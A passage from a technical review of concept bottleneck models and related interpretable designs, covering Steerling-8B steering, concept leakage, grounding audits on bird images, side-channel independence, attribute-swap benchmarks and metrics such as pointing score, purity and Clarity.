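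The objection is partly wrong about this design. Each active concept adds a known amount to a token's score, so changing its activation while holding the other parts fixed changes the score by a predictable amount. But the model computes its concept activations from h, after the backbone has done nearly all its computation. The concepts can therefore describe a prediction that the backbone determined in some other way. Guide Labs says it does not claim to make the whole model understandable.

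Concepts can also leak, meaning they carry information their names don't mention. In Guide Labs' example, a "sports" concept also carries information about gender, so its contribution to the score is exact, but its name only partly describes what is contributing.

Steering gives some evidence that the concepts affect what the model writes. To steer the model towards a concept, Guide Labs adds the concept's vector to the backbone's hidden states. It tried this with 72 random concepts, and a language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how clearly the concept appeared and for quality.

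| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering, before mid-training | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Concept described in the prompt, before mid-training | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering, before mid-training | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering brings out the intended concept more strongly than a prompt does, but the text is worse. Before mid-training, about a third of the concepts did not activate at any steering strength. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to steering, so the later scores partly reflect that training. They don't show that the model relies on the same concepts without steering.

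Correcting language models' mistakes is harder than changing their topic. *Interpretability without actionability*, which used Steerling-8B, concludes that mechanistic methods cannot correct their errors, even though the models' internal representations are near-perfect.

### Beyond 8 billion parameters

Steerling is far smaller and less capable than the leading language models of 2026, and most of the models in Guide Labs' comparison date from 2023 and 2024. Steerling's training also stopped at supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses. Leading models are then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good results. Guide Labs proposes including concepts in those rewards but hasn't tested this. If the rewards depend only on the answer, training could change what a concept's activation means, because it would reinforce whatever improves the answer.

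Guide Labs released the model's weights and the code for running it, but not the code for training it, so independent researchers can study the finished model but can't easily repeat its training. Barbiero and colleagues published code for their small Steerling-like models, so other teams can at least test the design on simple stories.

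## Does the accuracy come from the concepts shown to the user?

A model can give an accurate answer and display concepts that did not produce it, though a user will naturally assume they did. This can happen because of leakage or poor grounding, where a score depends on the wrong evidence. Researchers have found both faults in widely used models, mostly by testing them on the CUB bird dataset.

### How a score of 0.62 can identify a species

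Suppose species A and B both have red wings and match on every other concept in the model's list, so true concept values can't separate them. But suppose the concept predictor tends to score "red wing" at 0.62 for species A and 0.71 for species B. A head could then compute:

log-odds of B = 100 × ("red wing" − 0.665)

This gives −4.5 for A and +4.5 for B, which correspond to 1% and 99% probabilities of B, so the model now separates the two species almost perfectly. In both cases the user sees "red wing: present", which is true of the bird but doesn't explain why the model chose one species over the other. Concept accuracy is also perfect, because both scores round to "yes".

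Leakage of this kind can also cause an accurate correction to make a right prediction wrong. If a user looks at a bird of species A and confirms that its wing is red, the score becomes 1, the log-odds rise to 33.5 and the model switches from A to B.

Joint training encourages such a code because it barely raises the concept loss. If both species scored 0.665, the average concept loss for "red wing" would be 0.408. Scores of 0.62 and 0.71 raise that loss only to 0.410, while the task loss falls from 0.69 to 0.01.

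### How researchers discovered leakage

Early work in 2021 found leakage in jointly trained models and suggested training the concept predictor without the task labels. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that this doesn't prevent leakage. Their model classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". None of the images showed a 4 or a 5, so the true concept values were always "no" and should have allowed only 50% accuracy. The model reached 69%, although its concept predictor was trained without the odd-or-even labels. The predictor's confidence that a digit was not a 4 varied with the digit's shape, and the head learned to use that variation.

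In a second experiment, the label was positive if at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true, but the model had only two of them. Those two disagree half the time, and the label then depends on the missing concept, so their true values allow at most 75% accuracy. A jointly trained CBM exceeded 90%. Each of its two scores also carried information about the missing concept, predicting it with an AUROC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. Adding an unnamed third value to the bottleneck did not reliably help, because that value often did not match the missing concept.

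Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez measured the problem on the bird images in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). They used a strict form of concept accuracy that counts an image as correct only if the model gets all 112 concepts right.

| Model | Species correct | All 112 concepts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent training | 72.8% | 48.1% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 82.1% | 0.1% |
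| Hard | 79.5% | 68.0% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.7% | 81.4% |

The jointly trained model almost never got every concept right, yet it was nearly 10 points more accurate at identifying species than the independent model. Correcting its concepts made its species predictions worse, because each correction removed information the head was using.

The table makes hard models look better than they should. The concept predictor of the independent soft model learns only from concept labels, so leakage can't explain why it trails the hard model by 20 points. A more likely reason is that Havasi and colleagues trained the hard model for 150 passes through the data and the soft ones for 60.

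### Checking the birds' concepts against the photographs

Saralajew and colleagues did the most thorough audit of where accuracy on CUB comes from. Their baseline was a classifier that receives the workers' annotations for each photograph, which reaches 37.5% accuracy. Common CBMs and concept embedding models (CEMs) exceed 70%, so they must be using information beyond those annotations. Some of it could be legitimate visual detail.

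The models' concept accuracy is also suspiciously high. The CBM and CEM in the audit match about 95% of the usual labels, but a predictor that reported exactly what the workers saw would match only about 82%. Counting only the annotations that workers were sure of raises this to just 84%, so workers' uncertainty is not the main reason for the low match. Some of the difference between the models and the workers could come from models correcting workers' mistakes. But when a wing is out of view, a model has to infer its colour from other signs of the species to match the label.

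### Can the displayed scores account for the answer?

Saralajew and colleagues tested whether models use information that is missing from their concept scores. They trained a linear probe to predict the species from a finished model's concept scores alone. The bypass gap is the model's accuracy minus the probe's. They trained each model once with the usual class-level labels, which are the same for every image of a species, and once with the workers' image-level labels.

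| Model | Concept labels | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy | Bypass gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 7.2 |
| CEM | image-level | 67.5% | 52.2% | 15.3 |
| Joint CBM | class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 3.6 |
| Joint CBM | image-level | 58.2% | 57.2% | 1.0 |

A CEM passes a vector for each concept to the head but shows users only one score per concept. A probe on the vectors reached 75.0% accuracy with class-level labels and 68.6% with image-level labels, close to the CEM's accuracy. The information missing from the scores was therefore in the vectors, which users don't see.

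The plain CBM has no such vectors, so its 3.6-point gap can't come from a hidden path. Saralajew and colleagues suggest it may come from fitting the probe after training, whereas the CBM's head was trained together with its backbone. A few points of the CEM's class-level gap could have a similar cause, but the 15-point gap is too large to dismiss this way.

The audit also matched each image's yes-or-no concepts to the species with the most similar pattern. For the CEM with class-level labels, the matched species differed from the model's answer in about one image in five. In those cases, a user who looked up the displayed concepts in a bird guide could identify the wrong species.

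### Limiting each concept to a small patch

A small bypass gap shows only that the answer can be recovered from the scores. The scores may still lack grounding, because a typical backbone combines information from most of the image.

Saralajew and colleagues tested this by restricting how much of the image each concept score could use. They replaced ResNet-50 with BagNet, a related network in which each feature depends on one small square patch of pixels. For every concept, the model compares each patch with a learned vector and keeps the highest similarity as the score. A linear probe then predicts the species from these scores alone. All the models in the table used class-level labels.

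| What each patch feature can see | Training | Species accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the image (ResNet-50) | concepts only | 72% | 96% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | concepts only | 43% | 90% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | concepts only | 32% | 84% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | concepts only | 16% | 76% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | concepts and species | 55% | 71% |

The images are 224 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel patch covers about 2% of the area. Using patches of this size instead of the whole image lowered species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only about 5 points. Most of the lost information was therefore useful for naming the species but not much needed to match the concept labels.

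Leakage explains only part of the loss, however. Some concepts, such as the shape of a bird or a pattern across its wing, don't fit in a small patch, and concept accuracy falls steadily as the patches shrink. BagNet may also differ from ResNet-50 in ways other than its field of view. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they did not test every combination of settings, so the sweep doesn't show exactly how many points each cause contributes.

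They also point out that 43% is close to the 37.5% reference. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 43% model learned from class-level labels, while the reference uses image-level labels. The same model trained on image-level labels reached 25%, well below the reference.

Adding the task loss in joint training (last row of the table) raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. The scores became more useful for identifying the species but described the bird less accurately, even though each score still came from a small patch.

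Two other design choices had less clear effects. Giving each concept its own features instead of sharing them raised both accuracies, so it was not a cost of keeping concepts separate. The other choice was how to calculate the score. A standard CBM multiplies a feature vector z by a concept's weights w:

score = ‖w‖ × ‖z‖ × cos θ

The angle θ measures how well the image matches the concept, while the length ‖z‖ is the same for all concepts in an image. In a standard CBM, the two lengths together explained 99.7% of the variation in the scores. Fixing both lengths at 1 cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4% but barely changed concept accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the lengths carry information about the species. But their ResNet-50 model in the table also ignores length and reaches 72%, so a model can identify the species without using length.

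### Where does the model find a "black wing"?

Each BagNet score comes from one patch, so Saralajew and colleagues could compare that patch's position with CUB's part positions, which the model had not used in training. They counted a score as correctly located if its patch lay within about 34 pixels of the part, and tested only concepts that were present, visible and correctly predicted.

| Part named in the concept | Correctly located, class-level labels | Correctly located, image-level labels |
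|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model often used the head to predict the colour of the belly, wings or tail. The head is the best clue to a bird's species, and under these labels the species determines every concept. Image-level labels weakened this shortcut because two birds of the same species could have different concept labels. They did not help much with tails and legs, which are small and near the edge of the bird.

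A stricter test measured how often the patch was closer to the right part than to another part with the same kind of description, such as closer to the belly than to the back for "white". The class-level model was right 52% of the time and the image-level model 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Small patches therefore show where the evidence comes from without ensuring that the model uses the right evidence.

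### Blurring the evidence

The localisation test doesn't work on a CEM because its features cover the whole image. Saralajew and colleagues therefore blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes, measured how far the concept's score fell, and compared this with the drop from blurring a random area.

In the 33-pixel model, whose concept scores run from −1 to 1, blurring the correct part lowered the score by 0.44 on average, compared with about 0.08 for blurring a random area. In the CEM, whose scores run from 0 to 1, the drops were only 0.034 and 0.017, yet blurring the correct part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. A user comparing the original and blurred photographs would see the prediction change while the concept scores offered to explain it stayed almost the same.

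The two models had different backbones and image cropping, so their drops aren't directly comparable, but the CEM's result is clear on its own. The CEM's training also encourages this result, because class-level labels stay the same when a part is hidden.

The audit covers one dataset with rough annotations. It measures grounding but not corrections, so it doesn't test Saralajew and colleagues' argument that poor grounding makes corrections less reliable.

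### Measuring how much a model uses its side channel

Some models have an open side channel, so the useful measurement is how often it decides the answer. Debot and Marra run such a model in two modes. In default mode, the side channel carries information from the image. In bottleneck mode, a fixed value takes its place, such as its average over the training images, and only the concepts can tell one image from another. Their Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is:

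SIS = images with the same answer in both modes / all images

If 600 of 1,000 test images get the same answer, SIS is 60%. Debot and Marra report a margin of error of 2 points at 95% confidence for this example, but the inequality they cite gives about 4.3 points. A 2-point margin would require about 4,600 images.

SIS is easy to understand, but it needs a baseline when one answer is common. If a model answers "young" for 80% of faces in each mode, and its answers in the two modes are independent, they will still agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

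Havasi and colleagues had earlier proposed a completeness score, which divides the information that the concepts hold about the label by the information in the concepts and the image together:

completeness = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

Completeness measures whether the concepts could be enough to make the predictions, not whether the model uses them. Debot and Marra describe a linear head that puts zero weight on every concept and all its weight on one unnamed value. If that value repeats information already in the concepts, completeness is 100%, but the explanation is worthless because every displayed concept has zero weight.

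Debot and Marra plotted accuracy against SIS for five kinds of side-channel model on two datasets. The models passed on concepts only as yes-or-no values, so no extra information could leak through graded scores. On CelebA, the models predicted whether a face was male, young or attractive from its other annotated features, which do not fully determine the answer. On MNIST-Addition, the models predicted the sum of two handwritten digits, and the concepts identify both digits.

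Models trained only for accuracy had low SIS on both datasets, even when the digits alone would have been enough. Without a penalty, training does not favor concepts over a side channel that works equally well. Debot and Marra then added a loss term for disagreement between the two modes. On CelebA, this produced a range of trade-offs between accuracy and independence from the side channel. On the digits, models with a neural network as the head reached high accuracy without using the side channel.

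On the digits, models with simpler heads were accurate only when they depended on the side channel. Suppose a label is positive when exactly one of two concepts is true. No weighted sum of the two concepts can express this rule. But if a side channel supplies "the first and not the second" and "the second and not the first", a linear head can simply add them. A readable head can therefore make a model less explainable overall, because it can push the difficult part of the reasoning into a channel that nobody can read.

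The penalty can leave accuracy almost unchanged. The most accurate linear model on CelebA scored 84.9% without it and 84.8% with it. With the penalty, many of the largest weights for "young" were on concepts such as grey hair rather than on unnamed values. Models trained with the penalty also responded more to corrections. A design that gave the concepts their own loss, much like Barbiero and colleagues' isolated residual, raised SIS only slightly, so protecting the concept model from the side channel evidently doesn't stop the side channel from determining many answers.

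### The case for allowing leakage

When concepts are incomplete, Espinosa Zarlenga wants researchers to control leakage rather than eliminate it, and the 22-concept bird models showed why. Leakage counts as benign if the extra information covers what the image reveals about the label beyond the concepts, and if the information about each named concept is in the part of the model that changes when someone corrects that concept.

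Without the second condition, a correction can fail because it overwrites the extra information, as in the example with 0.62 and 0.71, or because it leaves a second copy of the concept's old value elsewhere in the model.

Experiments support the claim that leaky models can still respond to corrections. With 22 concepts, CEMs improved as users corrected them if training had included random corrections, but barely improved otherwise. CEMs trained without random corrections also responded when training added a loss that penalises wrong answers when all the concepts are correct. The same loss had made the model with 500 unnamed values respond to corrections, and it explains why that model's head resembled the concept-only one. The two heads shared 4.3 of their top five weights per species with the loss, but only 2.0 without it.

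One of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments also shows the limits of this evidence. During training, 22 of an ordinary network's internal values were overwritten with true concept values, but the network was never taught to predict the concepts. The finished network improved when users "corrected" those values. The values came to resemble the concepts, but their average AUROC was 81%, compared with about 94% for the concept models. So a network can respond well to corrections even if its uncorrected values are mediocre descriptions of the image.

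### What would separate harmless leakage from misleading leakage?

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga also co-authored, finds the two conditions insufficient. It proves that a model can meet the second condition exactly and the first as closely as one likes, while correcting a concept still adds an arbitrarily large squared error.

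Correcting a concept to its true value can make the model predict the wrong species. Suppose the concept predictor gets "red wing" backwards in dark photographs, and the side channel encodes whether a photograph is dark. The head learns to reverse the concept in dark photographs, and so predicts the right species. If a user then corrects "red wing", the head reverses the corrected value too, because the side channel still indicates that the photograph is dark.

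Verghese and colleagues distinguish between the harm caused by correcting every concept and the harm caused by correcting only a few. The second matters more in practice, since nobody will check a hundred concepts. The loss that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends reduced the harm from correcting every concept but did not reliably prevent harm from correcting a few, especially when important concepts were missing. Adding a penalty whenever one more correction increased the error made harmful corrections much rarer and less harmful, without reducing concept or task accuracy. If a model's leakage is harmless, correcting any few concepts, in any order, should not make its predictions worse on average.

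Measuring leaked information is a poor substitute for such tests. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored four designs on how much more information about the label their predicted concepts contain than the true concepts do. A CEM scored 0.098 and a plain CBM 0.052. A design called ECBM scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so its predictions don't rely on information leaked into the concepts.

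*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a more direct control, retraining each model with the concept labels shuffled between images so that they carry no information about the image or its label. A model that depends on its concepts should then do no better than guessing. The latent-class model passed this test, but label-free CBM leaked strongly.

Corrections and shuffled labels don't establish whether a displayed concept describes the part of the image the model used. If it does, blurring the wing should lower the "black wing" score more than blurring the background does. Turning off the side channel should also change only a small share of answers, or the screen should tell the user when an answer depends on it. Espinosa Zarlenga's 73% bird model has good results for corrections and for the weights in its head, but its evaluation did not include blurring or count how many answers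 change when the 500 unnamed values are held fixed. Those tests are needed to determine whether its leakage, which is known to be useful, is also harmless.

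## Do the concepts mean what their names say?

A concept score can be correct on almost every test image without depending on the property it is named after. Blue jays have blue crowns, so a model that recognises the species can score "blue crown" correctly on every photograph of a blue jay, whichever part of the bird it uses. To find out whether the score depends on the crown, someone has to change only the crown.

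Barbiero and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. Suppose that, in a person's judgement, a change to an image makes a property stronger. The model's concept keeps its meaning if the same change always raises the model's score:

if human(x′) > human(x), then model(x′) > model(x)

Here x is the original image and x′ the changed one. Only the direction matters, because people have no fixed units for roundness or redness. Concept accuracy is a weaker requirement because it covers only the images in the test set, where crown colour and species nearly always change together.

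The sheep-pain model's "extended V" score does not meet this definition, because the noses the model marked as "extended V" had a different shape. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán blame the data more than the design, since no model can learn a concept from one example.

### Swapping one attribute of a bird

Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, made the change with an image generator. When asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown, the generator tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. The team therefore generated two pictures at once from the same random noise, one of a blue jay and one of a bird that can easily have a yellow crown. At each step of removing noise, the method averages the generator's two predictions where they are similar and keeps them separate where they differ. It averages less as the pictures take shape. The team then discarded the second picture.

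For each pairing of a species with a new attribute, the team generated 500 images and kept the 50 in which a vision-language model was most confident of seeing the attribute. People then checked samples and removed unreliable pairings. The finished dataset, SUB, has 38,400 images of 33 species in 768 pairings.

The table shows how often people and models reported the new attribute and how often they still reported the one it replaced. The second group of results comes from CBM-Bench, the benchmark by Alshami and colleagues.

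| Study | Model | Reports the new attribute | Still reports the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bader and colleagues | People | 94.0% | 3.2% |
| | CEM | 45.7% | 12.8% |
| | CBM, independent training | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| | CBM, joint training | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| | CBM, separate network per concept | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Alshami and colleagues | SCBM, amortized | 34% | 48% |
| | AR-CBM | 34% | 50% |
| | MCBM | 33% | 41% |
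| | CEM | 33% | 48% |
| | SCBM, global | 31% | 49% |
| | Plain CBM | 28% | 39% |

All six models in CBM-Bench predicted the old attribute more often than the new one. The two columns average over different attributes, so small differences between them mean little, but the pattern fits models that recognise the species and fill in its usual concepts. When Bader and colleagues showed a CBM the yellow-crowned blue jay, it predicted exactly the concept values of an ordinary blue jay. Synthetic images may cause some errors, but they wouldn't easily explain why the models more often predict an attribute that is no longer in the picture.

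Every CBM detected the new attribute less often than a coin toss would, according to Bader and colleagues, though the comparison is a little unfair because a coin toss gives "present" half the time and most concepts are absent from most birds. The model with a separate network per concept almost never predicted either attribute. It seems to predict "absent" for nearly everything, yet its concept accuracy on CUB was 79.4%. The first CEM in the table followed the swaps best but had a concept accuracy of only 81.3%, while the independently trained CBM had 96.7% and favoured the old attribute.

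Labels for individual images helped slightly. With them, the independently trained CBM predicted the new attribute in 32.8% of cases and the old one in 26.4%. When Alshami and colleagues gave the concept loss more weight, the main effect was that models predicted "present" more often, for both new and old attributes.

Bader and colleagues also tested CLIP and similar models, whose scores many label-free CBMs learn from. These models chose one option from each group of attributes, such as all the crown colours, so guessing would be right 9.3% of the time. The best model chose the new attribute in 46.8% of cases, compared with 92.4% for people. The models chose the old attribute in 18% to 27% of cases, two to three times as often as guessing would. Large-scale pretraining evidently helps, but even the best model got more than half of the swaps wrong.

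### Ranking images by redness

Barbiero and colleagues tested vision-language models on a simpler property. They made copies of an image of a handwritten digit in steadily stronger red. They used CLIP to measure how similar each copy was to the word "red". They showed Moondream2 and Qwen2 two copies side by side, asked which was redder, and took the majority of three answers.

The three models gave conflicting answers on most pairs, and all three differed substantially from the true order. Moondream2 and Qwen2 could also give a different answer when the same two images swapped sides. A consistent ranking cannot depend on which image is on the left, so these answers do not measure redness.

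Moondream2 made the most mistakes, and Barbiero and colleagues corrected its ranking without any training. They generated example images, sorted them by redness and passed them through Moondream2's image encoder. They then matched each test image to the example with the most similar features. Ranking the test images by the positions of their matching examples reproduced the true order exactly. The encoder had therefore represented redness well enough to rank the images, and the errors arose when the rest of the model turned the encoder's features into an answer.

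The repair needs examples whose true order is already known. These are easy to get when a program controls the colour of a digit, but much harder to get for "curved beak" in photographs of real birds. Without the repair, a CBM that learns "red" from one of these models can reproduce that model's labels faithfully and still not measure redness.

### Where the evidence for a concept lies

CBM-Bench also checks whether a score depends on the right part of the image. Saralajew and colleagues tested this on a model that computes each score from a small patch, by checking whether the scores peaked on the part a person would look at. Alshami and colleagues instead use an attribution method, which estimates how much each region of the image contributed to the score. Their pointing score is:

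pointing score = positive attribution on the named part / positive attribution on the whole image

If the concept "tail" receives 10 units of positive attribution and 3 of them fall on the tail, the pointing score is 30%. The table gives the range of scores across the six supervised models for three attribution methods. The last column gives the score that attribution spread evenly over the image would get. This equals the average share of the image that a part covers, calculated from the part sizes Alshami and colleagues list.

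| Dataset | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input × Gradient | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 26–40% | 53–68% | 22–29% | – |
| PartImageNet | 11–17% | 20–23% | 11–12% | 7% |
| Pascal-Part | 6–7% | 8–10% | 5–6% | 5% |

On Pascal-Part, hardly more of the attribution falls on the right part than if it were spread evenly, although five of the six models predict 96% or 97% of the concept values correctly. The attribution methods may account for some of this. Grad-CAM on the last layer of a ResNet-50 divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid, and many of the parts are smaller than one cell, which covers about 2% of the image.

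Scores may be higher on CUB because the target is easier to hit. The sizes listed for CUB are for whole birds, not parts. If the pointing score used the same outlines, a score of 40% would mean that most of the attribution fell outside the bird.

The choice of attribution method also changes which model looks best. On Pascal-Part, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM rank the six models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.94, but the correlation between Grad-CAM and Input × Gradient is −0.37. On CUB, the average correlation between methods is only 0.16. The pointing score therefore can't reliably show that one design is better grounded than another, though it is still reasonable evidence that grounding is weak on small parts.

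### Training concepts on the right region

A model can learn where its evidence should come from if people mark the regions. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) train an evidence-aligned CBM (EA-CBM) this way in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*. For each concept, the model computes a score at each of 16 × 16 positions in the image and passes the average to the head.

Three extra losses use the marked regions during training. The first matches the features inside a region to the right concept, so that features from a wing activate "wing" rather than "tail". The second rewards positive evidence inside the region and penalises it outside. The third compares two copies of the image, one damaged at the named part and the other at a different part of similar size, and rewards a larger fall in the score for the first copy.

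Yan, Feng and colleagues count a hit when a 90 × 90 pixel window around the strongest attribution touches the right region. This test is lenient because the window covers about 16% of a 224 × 224 pixel image. The table compares versions of EA-CBM on CUB, all with a CLIP ViT-L/14 backbone. Concept precision is mean average precision, which is high when images that show a concept rank above images that don't.

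| Model | Task accuracy | Hits | Concept precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA-CBM | 85.9% | 98.4% | 32.0% |
| Without the region losses | 86.2% | 17.8% | 32.8% |
| With the whole backbone frozen | 75.5% | 95.5% | 25.1% |

The best of twelve earlier CBMs had a hit rate of 56.2%. The region losses raised EA-CBM's hit rate by about 80 points but barely changed its task accuracy or concept precision. Accuracy is therefore almost no guide to where a concept's evidence comes from. Moving that evidence to the right place also didn't make the model better at identifying what was there, so a score for "red wing" can depend on the wing and still be wrong about its colour.

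EA-CBM was slightly more accurate than the black-box baseline, a linear probe on the frozen backbone that scored 84.4%. However, it also trained CLIP's last transformer block, which has roughly 12.6 million weights. Without that training, EA-CBM had few trained weights and its concepts were still well grounded, but its accuracy was 9 points below the probe's.

Because marking regions is expensive, the team also tried using concept labels and regions for only 5% of the training images. EA-CBM's hit rate on CUB was still 29 points higher than the best earlier model's. In a separate test on six datasets, removing the named part lowered a concept's score by 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations on average, while removing another part lowered it by at most 0.21. The evidence for a concept was thus in the right place and affected its score, although the effect was small on some datasets.

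### Purity, leakage and deletion

Even a well-located score may not be specific to one concept. CBM-Bench's purity measure asks whether each true concept has a single predicted concept that matches it much better than any other. It starts from the variation of information (VI), which adds the uncertainty left about the true concept once the predicted one is known to the uncertainty left in the other direction. VI is zero when the two always determine each other. Then:

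agreement = 1 / (1 + VI)

purity = best agreement − second-best agreement, averaged over concepts

Suppose the true concept "red wing" has a VI of 0.25 with the predicted "red wing" and 1 with the predicted "red tail", which is its next-best match. The agreements are 0.8 and 0.5, so the purity is 0.3. Even a perfect model would score low if red wings and red tails usually occurred together, because both predictions would match the true "red wing" well. We can therefore use purity to compare models on the same dataset, but not to compare results across datasets.

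For leakage, the benchmark calculates how much more information each predicted concept carries about the label than the true concept does, as a share of the total uncertainty about the label:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; Y) − I(c; Y)] / H(Y))

A yes-or-no prediction that nearly always equals the true value can carry little extra information, so hard models should score close to zero, and they do. But the measure is computed for one concept at a time, so it can miss information that several concepts carry only in combination.

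The deletion test measures how many concepts a prediction depends on. It ranks the concepts by how much removing each one changes the score of the correct label, sets them to zero in that order, and averages the accuracy over the whole process. On CUB, this average was 7% to 9% for the hard models, 10% for the plain CBM and 11% for the MCBM, but 47% for the CEM. A user who read only the CEM's most important concepts would miss much of what supports its answer. The hard models' average of 1% on PartImageNet is weak evidence that they depend on few concepts, because their accuracy was only about 10% before any were removed.

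Overall, hard models had purer concepts, leaked almost nothing and depended on fewer concepts. They were no less accurate than the soft models on CUB, but were more than 60 points less accurate on PartImageNet, whose concepts cannot separate the classes. They were also no better grounded, with similar results on the swapped birds and similar pointing scores. Limiting a score to "yes" or "no" restricts how much information it can carry, but not which part of the image that information comes from.

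Alshami and colleagues combine leakage, purity and the pointing score into an "intervention risk", which is higher for soft models. This is a rough guide at best, because it doesn't measure what happens when someone corrects a concept, and it changes with the attribution method.

### How many of the displayed concepts are right?

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, take the viewpoint of someone reading the concepts a model used for one photograph. They combine three quantities, each between 0 and 1. Accuracy A is the share of correct labels. Precision P is the share of the active concepts that annotators marked as present in that image. Sparsity S is the share of all concepts that are inactive. Clarity is their harmonic mean:

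Clarity = 3 / (1/A + 1/P + 1/S)

A harmonic mean stays low if any one of its parts is low, so high accuracy can't make up for wrong concepts. The next table compares three models on CUB with all 312 attributes. All three use features from the same CLIP ViT-L/14, but they differ in where their concept scores come from and how they select active concepts. The numbers of active and correct concepts are estimates from the reported averages.

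| Concept scores | Selection method | Accuracy | Active concepts | Correct concepts | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | L0 | 83.2% | 51 | 8 | 15.3% | 0.33 |
| CLIP similarity | Bernoulli | 76.4% | 14 | 2–3 | 18.2% | 0.38 |
| Trained on human labels | Bernoulli | 77.5% | 11 | 6 | 53.8% | 0.72 |

The L0 method penalises the number of active concepts, while the Bernoulli method learns a probability that each concept is needed. The first row is the most accurate model and the last is the clearest. Panousis and Marcos show both models' concepts for the same two photographs, of a Brewer's blackbird and a great crested flycatcher. The most accurate model gives a long list of concepts that mostly don't agree with the annotations. The clearest model's list is shorter and mostly agrees with them.

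Annotators had marked 28 concepts for the blackbird and 30 for the flycatcher, each a little under 10% of the list. Concepts chosen at random would be right nearly 10% of the time, not far below the most accurate model's 15.3%. A post-hoc CBM using the same attributes reached only 10.9%, although Panousis and Marcos note that its designers intended such methods for larger concept sets.

The clearest model is 5.7 points less accurate than the most accurate one. But the two Bernoulli models have almost the same accuracy, so accuracy alone doesn't show that one identifies its concepts correctly three times as often as the other. It does so because it learned them from human labels.

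Clarity has weaknesses too. Its sparsity term depends on the length of the concept list, so using 51 concepts gives a sparsity of 0.84 when the list has 312 but would give 0.99 if it had 5,000, although the user has just as much to read. CUB's annotations are also unreliable, so some concepts that count as wrong may be right. Precision doesn't test grounding, since a model can recognise the species and infer the correct concept from it.

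### Concepts that get their names afterwards

Measuring precision requires annotations, which don't exist for concepts that a model discovers by itself. DN-CBM names such a concept after the word with the closest CLIP vector, but that word can still describe the concept poorly.

Task accuracy can't reveal a bad name, as the tests with random words showed. Tapli and colleagues found the same with terms from Roman law. They propose checking a list of concepts before training by converting each image's concept scores into probabilities and calculating their entropy. Entropy is low when a few concepts stand out, as they should if the list suits the images. With four concepts, for example, probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% have an entropy of 0.24 bits, while four equal probabilities have 2 bits. The check can show that Roman law is a poor vocabulary for photographs, but it can't show that a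 particular concept has the right name.

CBM-Bench measures the coherence of each discovered concept separately. It takes the image regions that an attribution method highlights for the concept and calculates their average similarity across images, using features from DINOv2, a pretrained vision network. On a set of everyday photographs, the averages for five models ranged from 0.16 to 0.35, where 1 would mean identical features. The two highest came from MSAE and CFM, which use Matryoshka sparse autoencoders. These learn nested sets of concepts, in which a small set captures the broad content and larger sets add detail.

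High coherence doesn't guarantee good grounding. A "tail" concept that highlights the whole dog in every picture would be coherent and still wrong. Low coherence is also hard to interpret, because a concept might have several distinct meanings or just vary a lot in appearance. Alshami and colleagues therefore compare two measures of multiple meanings, both based on the 15 images that activate a concept most strongly:

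- **Concept Polysemantic Entropy (CPE)** has a vision-language model describe the highlighted regions in short phrases. It groups similar phrases and calculates the entropy of the groups. If all the phrases are about wheels, CPE is low.
- **Visual Polysemanticity Score (VPS)** sorts the DINOv2 features of the regions into two to six clusters. If the clusters are clearly separate, the concept counts as having several meanings. VPS is the share of such concepts in the model.

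The two measures contradict each other. CPE rates all five models as having concepts with many meanings and ranks MSAE and CFM among the worst, while VPS ranks these two among the best. With a low threshold for separating clusters, VPS found several meanings in 33% of CFM's concepts and 39% of MSAE's on the everyday photographs, compared with 62% for DN-CBM.

Alshami and colleagues prefer VPS, which they designed. They argue that language can hide visual differences, since one phrase may cover things that look quite different. That would explain why CPE misses some multiple meanings, but not why it finds so many. To explain the high number, they point to the way CPE cuts out the highlighted regions, which can leave misleading fragments for the language model to describe.

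Alshami and colleagues also asked 45 people to judge 60 concepts. The judgements had a correlation of 0.51 with VPS (reported p = 0.023) and 0.18 with CPE (reported p = 0.002). With equal sample sizes, the larger correlation would have the smaller p-value. These figures would fit about 20 data points for VPS and 300 for CPE, so the two correlations may not be comparable. The researchers do not claim that the difference between them is statistically significant.

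Even a perfect measure of this kind would not test whether a concept's name is correct. A concept that responds only to steel cables has a single meaning, but "bridge" would be the wrong name for it. Testing the name would require pictures of bridges without cables and cables without bridges, much as SUB separates a yellow crown from the birds that usually have one.

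## Do people understand these models better and decide better with them?

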